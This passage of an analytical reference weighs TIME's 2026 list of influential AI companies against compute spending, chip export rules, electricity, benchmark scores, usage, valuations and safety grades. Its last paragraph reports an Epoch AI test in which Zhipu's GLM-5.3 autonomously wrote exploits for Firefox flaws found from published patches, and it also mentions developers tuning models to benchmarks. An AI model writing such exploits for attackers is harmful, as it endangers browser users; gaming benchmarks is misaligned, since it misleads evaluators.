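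The slowest of these steps limits the result. A company that owns 100,000 chips but has power for 60,000 can use only 60,000. Spending is sometimes delayed too. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside companies delivered data-center capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

A data center with a capacity of one gigawatt can draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A rough estimate of the capacity that a budget can buy is:

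capacity in gigawatts = spending ÷ cost per gigawatt

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At $55 billion per gigawatt, Amazon's $220 billion would buy 4 gigawatts. ByteDance's $30 billion would buy about 0.55 gigawatts, and $70 billion would buy about 1.3.

Amazon's result is probably somewhat too high, because part of its budget goes to warehouses, robots and satellites. If that part were a quarter, 3 gigawatts would remain. Amazon's use of Trainium chips pushes the estimate down, because it does not pay Nvidia's profit on them. The rate at which Amazon installs chips provides an independent check. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. If each chip needs 1.5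 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a year's worth of chips would draw 3.4 gigawatts.

ByteDance's capacity is harder to estimate, mainly because it rents most of its data-center space, so its landlords pay for much of the construction. But counting only the chips gives a similar answer. If half of the $30 billion goes to chips at $35 billion per gigawatt, ByteDance can fill a little over 0.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Chinese chips have different prices and do less work per watt than Nvidia's best, and memory has become more expensive since Huang gave his figure. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that Amazon is adding several times as much capacity as ByteDance, but not exactly how many times.

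ByteDance already uses far more than half a gigawatt. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company occupies about 20% of China's more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts. But ByteDance built that up over many years, and much of it probably houses ordinary servers for Douyin and other apps. Such servers cost much less per gigawatt than AI accelerators.

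### American and Chinese limits on buying Nvidia chips

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips. Buying Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer its newest, requires permission from both the US and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, made American permission easier to get. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The change does not cover more advanced chips, and it is unlikely to help Zhipu, which is on the Entity List and so faces a separate presumption of refusal.

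Feng reported in May that the Chinese government had not yet given its own permission for local companies to import the H200 and was urging them to use more Chinese chips. China is short of computing, but every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei. The government seems willing to accept slower progress in AI now so that Chinese chipmakers get the customers they need to improve.

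Many companies avoided both restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The chips stayed in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and engineers in Beijing used them over the internet. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule against this, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November. It took effect four days later.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule goes by where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February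 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 has a rating of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. They would draw about 1 megawatt, compared with the half gigawatt that ByteDance could add in a year. A small Chinese company could still rent enough chips to adapt an open-weight model, but not enough to train a leading one. The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, so a large company couldn't stay under the limit by spreading that work over many small ones.

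BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so Amazon can equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, as long as it doesn't rent too much of the center to Chinese customers.

Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes doesn't include a reversal of January's policy on the H200, so that policy probably still applied in December. American law may therefore allow Alibaba to import an H200 into China while making it hard to rent the same chip in Singapore. Restricting rentals still makes some sense, because data centers abroad could also offer newer chips that China can't import.

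### Chips from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance

The November rule quickly changed Chinese companies' buying plans. On 3 December TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) summarized a Reuters report that all three were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of that. The companies had not settled the amounts.

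Huawei is likely to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier. ByteDance plans to buy from Huawei and Cambricon and to invest more in its own processors. According to Dina, ByteDance uses inference chips from the American company Qualcomm and chips it designed itself based on Arm and RISC-V, two standard sets of instructions for processors. Alibaba is relying more on T-Head, its chip design unit.

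Designing chips makes sense for a company of ByteDance's size for the same reasons it does for Amazon. But ByteDance and Alibaba have no factories for advanced chips, so they need a manufacturer, and American rules restrict Chinese designers' access to the best ones abroad.

The November rule tightened this restriction too. Manufacturers already had to presume that an advanced processor from a designer without American approval was a restricted data-center chip. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. A factory in Taiwan now has more reason to refuse an order from a Chinese designer.

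More orders will therefore go to factories in China, which also make Huawei's chips. If these factories could make a million AI chips a year, and Huawei had ordered 800,000 while ByteDance and Alibaba each wanted 200,000 of their own design, the factories would be 200,000 chips short. Reuters named domestic production capacity as one of the main limits on the companies' plans. In-house designs give ByteDance and Alibaba more bargaining power with Huawei and chips better suited to their own models, but they add little to China's total supply until the factories expand.

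### Electricity in the United States and China

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 28, according to Caixin Global. SemiAnalysis gave a lower figure for China, more than 24 gigawatts, probably because it counts capacity differently.

| | United States | China |
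|---|---|---|
| Data-center capacity, end of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts |
| Expected capacity in 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 67 gigawatts |
| Average addition per year | 9.6 gigawatts | 7.8 gigawatts |
| Expected growth per year | About 14% | About 19% |

China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and the United States about 4,400. If every data center ran at full power all year, data centers would use about 10% of the electricity in the United States and less than 3% in China. With the data center capacity projected for 2030 and today's electricity generation, those shares would be about 20% and 6%. Actual use is lower because data centers rarely run at full power, but the difference between the two countries still explains why American companies worry more about finding power for new sites.

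Cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of the data center itself. A gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If a Chinese company paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and an American one paid 8 cents, the Chinese company would save about $260 million a year. But if the data center cost $55 billion and lasts five years, it costs $11 billion a year before electricity, so the saving is about 2%. Getting power a year earlier is worth far more than a low price, because expensive chips lose value while they sit unused.

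Plentiful power also makes it easier to use less efficient chips. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same work, a company in China can connect twice the power, while an American company that is short of power can't. In August China's main economic planning agency discussed coordinating computing capacity with new power systems and communications networks, which could make it even easier to connect more power.

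The IEA forecasts that China will add about four-fifths as many gigawatts a year as the United States, although Chinese companies spend at most about a quarter as much. This is partly because land and construction are cheaper in China. American companies also spend some of their budgets abroad and probably devote a larger share of their new capacity to expensive AI chips. For the same reasons, the gap in AI computing is likely to be much wider than the gap in gigawatts.

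### Whether power and efficient models make up for fewer chips

The main evidence that Chinese companies can manage with less is their results. A UBS Securities analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* estimated that leading Chinese internet companies spent about a tenth as much as their American peers in 2025, yet developed models with similar performance. Their capital expenditure was 10% of revenue, compared with 27% at the American companies. Since then, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has come close to the best American models, and designs such as GLM-5's have kept down the computation needed for each token.

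The comparison of spending with performance is misleading, though. Most of a cloud company's data centers serve customers and don't train its next model, so Amazon's budget is a poor guide to what a good model costs. Chinese companies also rented some of their computing abroad, which doesn't appear as capital expenditure, and some of their models' performance may come from distilling American models.

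An efficiency advantage is also hard to keep, because competitors can adopt the same methods. Suppose a Chinese company has a fifth as much computing power as an American competitor but needs only half as much calculation per token, so it can serve two-fifths as many tokens. If the competitor adopts its method, that falls to a fifth. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, as DeepSeek did with the one Zhipu used in GLM-5, so American companies can get the same savings and still have more chips.

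People at the Chinese companies have acted as if computing power were scarce. Zhou Chang, who led the technical work on Qwen, left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024 and cited a lack of computing resources, according to Caixin's digest. In November Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new American rule would slow their growth in AI. Cheap electricity would not have solved either problem, because it can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of chips.

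Money may become the tighter limit later. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) also argued that China invests too little in AI, because private companies pay for the models while much of the benefit goes to the wider economy. For the largest companies, chips still seem to matter more. Tencent is looking for something else to buy with the money it set aside for Nvidia, and ByteDance can borrow $29.6 billion on better terms than before. DeepSeek and other start-ups are more likely to run out of money first.

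ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming told the company's AI staff that it was also short of data, according to 金融界. He said its leading competitors trained their models on several orders of magnitude more data than ByteDance used for its Seed language models, meaning at least 100 times as much. Training on more data would take more computing power, which would worsen the company's computing shortage. Zhang thought ByteDance could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030.

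## Whether other measures pick the same ten companies

TIME published no scores, so the best way to test its list is to compare it with measures that cover many companies. OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Meta do well on most of these measures, while Mistral and Hugging Face do well on almost none. DeepSeek has a better claim to a place than several companies TIME chose.

### Model capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research institute, set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a logistic curve:

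expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 161 should score about 90% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%. If the difficulty were 125 instead, both would score over 99%, and it would be hard to tell which is better. Hard benchmarks therefore have more effect on the ranking of the best models.

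The scores below come from Epoch AI's data and cover models released before TIME published its list on 27 April.

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | On TIME's AI list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.3 | Yes |
| Alphabet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | Yes |
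| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.4 | No |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April | 149.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | No |

The top four are all on TIME's list. Meta's position is surprising after the poor reception of Llama 4, and it means that capability, as well as the size of its apps, could justify Meta's inclusion. The next five companies are too close to rank, because their scores are within 2.5 points of each other and Epoch's uncertainty range for each score is nine or ten points wide. TIME chose two of these five, but their scores are not a good reason to prefer them to the other three.

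GLM-5, the model TIME praised, looks weaker in Epoch's data than in TIME's account. It scores 146.5, about 3 points below Claude Opus 4.5 and 7 below Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scores above Claude Opus 4.5, but it came out only three weeks before the list, probably too late for TIME's entry.

Small leads can also disappear when Epoch AI adds new results, because it recalculates all the scores together. In an earlier version of the data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points. In a later version, GPT-5.2 led by 0.3, although neither model had changed.

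The index can also underrate specialized models, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index overrates Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's offices. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

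A second index gives a slightly different order. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model scoring 51 or more on its Intelligence Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI, Meta and Moonshot. Google was not among them, although it had been third on Epoch's ECI in April. Google recovered in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

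### Users and tokens

Counting the users of AI assistants favors different companies. ChatGPT probably had the largest audience in April, followed by Meta AI, the Gemini app and Doubao. The order is uncertain because the companies' figures mix weekly and monthly counts from different dates, but the makers of all four assistants are on TIME's list.

User counts miss companies that sell mainly to businesses and programmers, such as Anthropic. They also don't measure Hugging Face's influence, because a person who uses an app built on a model from its site may never have heard of the company.

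Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent many companies' models, produces a very different list. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in mid-July the five models with the most weekly tokens there came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Of those five companies, only Zhipu is on TIME's list.

OpenRouter's ranking is a poor guide to the whole market. Businesses that want Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day mostly pass through its own apps and cloud. The ranking also lists models rather than companies, so a company's three models at 8% each would all rank below a rival's only model at 10%, even though the company has a larger total share.

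Tokens also differ greatly in price. At July's prices, a dollar bought 20,000 output tokens from Anthropic's Fable or about 1.15 million from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could therefore generate 50 times as many output tokens as Fable and still earn less from them. The ranking is good evidence that developers use cheap Chinese models heavily, but not that they have stopped paying for American ones.

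### Company value

A list of the most valuable companies with large AI businesses would probably begin with Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. It would leave out Zhipu, Mistral and Hugging Face, and the values of Alphabet and Amazon would reflect advertising and retail as well as AI.

The Hurun Research Institute, known for its lists of rich people, reduces this problem by including only Chinese companies whose core business is AI computing or algorithms. Beijing Evening News' *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026) reported that the chip designer Cambricon was first, at 630 billion yuan (about $90 billion). Zhipu and Moonshot were also among the 50. Hurun's rule probably excludes Alibaba and ByteDance, two of TIME's three Chinese companies, because their main businesses are shopping and apps.

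Hurun used share prices from 9 January, the day after Zhipu's shares began trading. By the end of April, Zhipu was worth about seven times as much. Its technology had improved, but its influence had almost certainly not grown sevenfold. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and those expectations can change much faster than the number of people who use its products.

*The AI 100* (2026), by the technology newsletter Newcomer and the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, covers only private companies. They unveiled the ranking at a conference in San Francisco on 12 November. They considered revenue, valuation and market share, as well as less measurable qualities such as people and culture. Valuation alone did not decide the order, since the software company Cognition, worth $48 billion, is sixth, ahead of the defense company Anduril, worth $90 billion.

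Anthropic is first at $965 billion and OpenAI second at $852 billion, together about half of the hundred companies' combined value of $3.5 trillion. No other company from TIME's ten is in the top ten, though Alphabet's Waymo is fifth. The rule explains most of this difference, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu have listed shares and Hugging Face belongs to Nvidia. Anthropic's shares began trading a week later, so it would no longer have qualified either.

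ByteDance is private, and with a yearly profit of roughly $50 billion it is surely worth more than most of Newcomer and Bessemer's top ten. They may have left it out because they concentrated on companies that American venture capitalists can invest in. This is more likely than that they don't regard it as an AI company, since they put the payments company Stripe fourth. Bessemer may own shares in some of the companies it ranked.

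### A scoring illustration

The following calculation tests whether a simple formula would pick the same eight AI model developers as TIME. It is this reference's own illustration, not an attempt to reconstruct TIME's method. It covers eleven developers: eight from TIME's list, plus DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI. It leaves out Amazon and Hugging Face because TIME probably chose Amazon for its computing power and Hugging Face for sharing other companies' models.

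score = (capability weight × capability rank) + (user weight × user rank)

Each rank converts to a score of (11 − place) ÷ 10, so first place gets 1 and last place gets 0. Alibaba, for example, is seventh in capability and fifth in users, so it scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, its combined score is 0.5. A second version gives 75% of the weight to users, and a third gives 75% to capability.

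The first nine capability places follow Epoch's scores for April. Placing ByteDance tenth is a deliberately harsh assumption. Mistral is last because Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 30 April that the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese and that the two best from outside China were from Google and Nvidia. The first four places for users follow the order given above, and the rest are rough guesses.

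| Company | Capability place | User place | Equal weights | Favoring users | Favoring capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1.00, in | 1.00, in | 1.00, in |
| Alphabet | 3 | 3 | 0.80, in | 0.80, in | 0.80, in |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | 0.80, in | 0.85, in | 0.75, in |
| Anthropic | 2 | 8 | 0.60, in | 0.45, in | 0.75, in |
| Alibaba | 7 | 5 | 0.50, in | 0.55, in | 0.45, in |
| ByteDance | 10 | 4 | 0.40, in | 0.55, in | 0.25, out |
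| DeepSeek | 8 | 6 | 0.40, in | 0.45, in | 0.35, in |
| Moonshot | 5 | 9 | 0.40, in | 0.30, out | 0.50, in |
| xAI | 9 | 7 | 0.30, out | 0.35, in | 0.25, out |
| Zhipu | 6 | 11 | 0.25, out | 0.13, out | 0.38, in |
| Mistral | 11 | 10 | 0.05, out | 0.08, out | 0.03, out |

Each version picks six of TIME's eight, which is close to chance, since a random choice of eight companies from these eleven would match almost six on average. Every version includes OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba, as well as DeepSeek, which TIME left out. None includes Mistral. Zhipu replaces ByteDance only when capability counts most.

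Small changes in rank could change which companies make the cutoff. If ByteDance's best model belonged in seventh place for capability, ByteDance would replace DeepSeek in the last column. If Zhipu had more users than Moonshot and the two swapped places, Zhipu would replace Moonshot in the equal-weight version. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the gaps between companies. OpenAI's five-point lead over Anthropic counts the same as Alibaba's lead of less than a tenth of a point over DeepSeek.

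The formula also leaves out qualities TIME praised in several of its choices. Adding a third measure, for developers' use of open-weight models, would help Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. A measure of independence from American and Chinese suppliers would help Mistral, but there is no obvious way to calculate it.

### The main omissions

Nvidia, Tencent, Huawei and SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, are among the most notable omissions from the AI list, but all four are on TIME's main list of 100 companies. Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot are on neither list. Being on the main list doesn't by itself explain why a company is missing from the AI list, because six of the ten AI companies are on both. But if TIME assigned every company to one sector, as its total of 205 companies suggests, each of the four is probably on another sector's list.

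Nvidia has the strongest case for influence of the companies TIME left out. Most of the ten use its chips, and it receives more than half of what a typical AI data center costs. It also makes one of the two best open-weight models from outside China, so it would qualify even as a model developer. TIME had a separate list for hardware, which is an argument against including Nvidia, but that argument is weaker because TIME apparently chose Amazon for its Trainium chips. Nvidia's largest customers are also becoming less dependent on it. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Broadcom had doubled the computing capacity it shipped in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in a single quarter.

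Microsoft's absence is harder to explain. Subtracting the forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta from the four companies' combined spending plans leaves about $170 billion for Microsoft in 2026, more than Meta plans to spend. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to businesses that already use its software and cloud. The best argument for leaving it out is that much of its influence in AI depends on models from OpenAI, which is already on the list. But TIME also chose Hugging Face, which depends even more on other companies' models. Microsoft may be on another sector list, where its software and games would also count.

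DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such alternative, since they do little except develop AI models. TIME most likely considered them and preferred others. Competitors have adopted DeepSeek's methods, and Zhipu used one in GLM-5. In early 2026 DeepSeek also led in downloads of very large open-weight models and in their use on OpenRouter. If influence means that others adopt a company's work, DeepSeek probably deserved a place more than Zhipu did.

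Timing is the best argument against including DeepSeek. TIME looks for companies with something new to report, and DeepSeek had little in March. It released V4 only three days before TIME published the list, and its previous major model was from December. V4 was also well behind the American models. The US government's testing center put the gap at about eight months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Epoch's scores suggest a similar gap, since V4-Pro is almost level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

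Moonshot's case looks much stronger now than it did in April. Kimi K2.6 had the highest Chinese score on Epoch's index when TIME's list came out, but it was a week old and its lead over Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was negligible. Moonshot's breakthrough, Kimi K3, came in July, too late for TIME to consider. Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world with 57 points, three behind Claude Fable 5. In April, Zhipu also had a stock market listing and support for seven makers of Chinese chips, and Moonshot had neither.

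Like ByteDance, Tencent can promote an AI assistant to an enormous audience, through its own messaging app, WeChat. It had less success than ByteDance, despite a larger advertising budget. Tencent's position has improved since April, with a model in OpenRouter's top five and a popular office tool, WorkBuddy, so TIME would have had more reason to choose it in December.

Huawei is less visible to consumers but matters more to the other Chinese companies. TIME praised Zhipu partly for working with Chinese chips, and Huawei's are the most important of these, so including Zhipu but not Huawei is somewhat inconsistent. The hardware list is a better reason for omitting Huawei than for omitting Nvidia, because Huawei sells many products besides AI chips and its own language models are less important.

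xAI had a weaker case than Moonshot or DeepSeek in April. Its Grok model was the last of the nine in Epoch's table, though the difference was small, and it was not available for other companies to build into their products. TIME may also have treated xAI as part of SpaceX and put SpaceX in a different sector. xAI caught up in the summer, when Grok 4.5 reached 54 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

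### TIME's August list of people

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published in August, includes the heads of all three Chinese companies on the April list. One of them, Alibaba's Eddie Wu, was on the issue's cover, according to TMTPost. The August list also includes people from three companies that the April list omitted: Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin, Huawei's He Tingbo, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

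TIME put most company executives in two of the list's four groups, Leaders and Innovators. Neither Jensen Huang of Nvidia nor DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng is in these groups, although both were on the list in 2025. Huang's absence more likely reflects a preference for new names than a loss of influence in the year before Nvidia bought Hugging Face. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) described the edition as featuring "the best new additions", though the preference was not strict, since Musk and Sam Altman returned.

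All of the ten AI companies except Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face have someone among the Leaders or Innovators. The list of people also covers Chinese AI more broadly than the April list. Besides the four model developers and Huawei, these groups include executives from the chip manufacturer SMIC, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker AgiBot. TIME can more easily recognize these executives than their companies, because a list of people has no separate edition for hardware or cars.

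### Safety grades

A company can be influential without doing well on safety. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts judged them on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. The index covers seven of TIME's ten companies and omits Amazon, ByteDance and Hugging Face.

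| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba (Alibaba Cloud) | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers how well a company is prepared to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They also criticized Anthropic's military work, so even the highest grade is a weak endorsement.

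The overall order matches the order of capability in April, except that Anthropic and OpenAI are reversed. Large American developers have more staff to test their models and publish more about what they find, and the index rewards both, so the match does not mean that better models are safer. DeepSeek and xAI had models about as capable as Alibaba's, yet both got an F.

Because the grades rely on published information, they may be unfair to companies that do more than they disclose. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Zhipu nor Alibaba has published a full safety framework, and their grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. But both did better than Meta on current harms. Mistral, which TIME honored twice in 2026, came last of the nine. The experts faulted its weak results on safety benchmarks and its leaders' habit of playing down the risks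 of advanced AI.

The index came too early to cover a test that Epoch AI published in the autumn. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had broken into six versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. Developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before all users have installed the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. Epoch ran the test under controlled conditions, but criminals can download the same model. Anthropic can close the account of someone who uses Claude for such attacks, whereas Zhipu can't withdraw GLM-5.3 from people who already have it.
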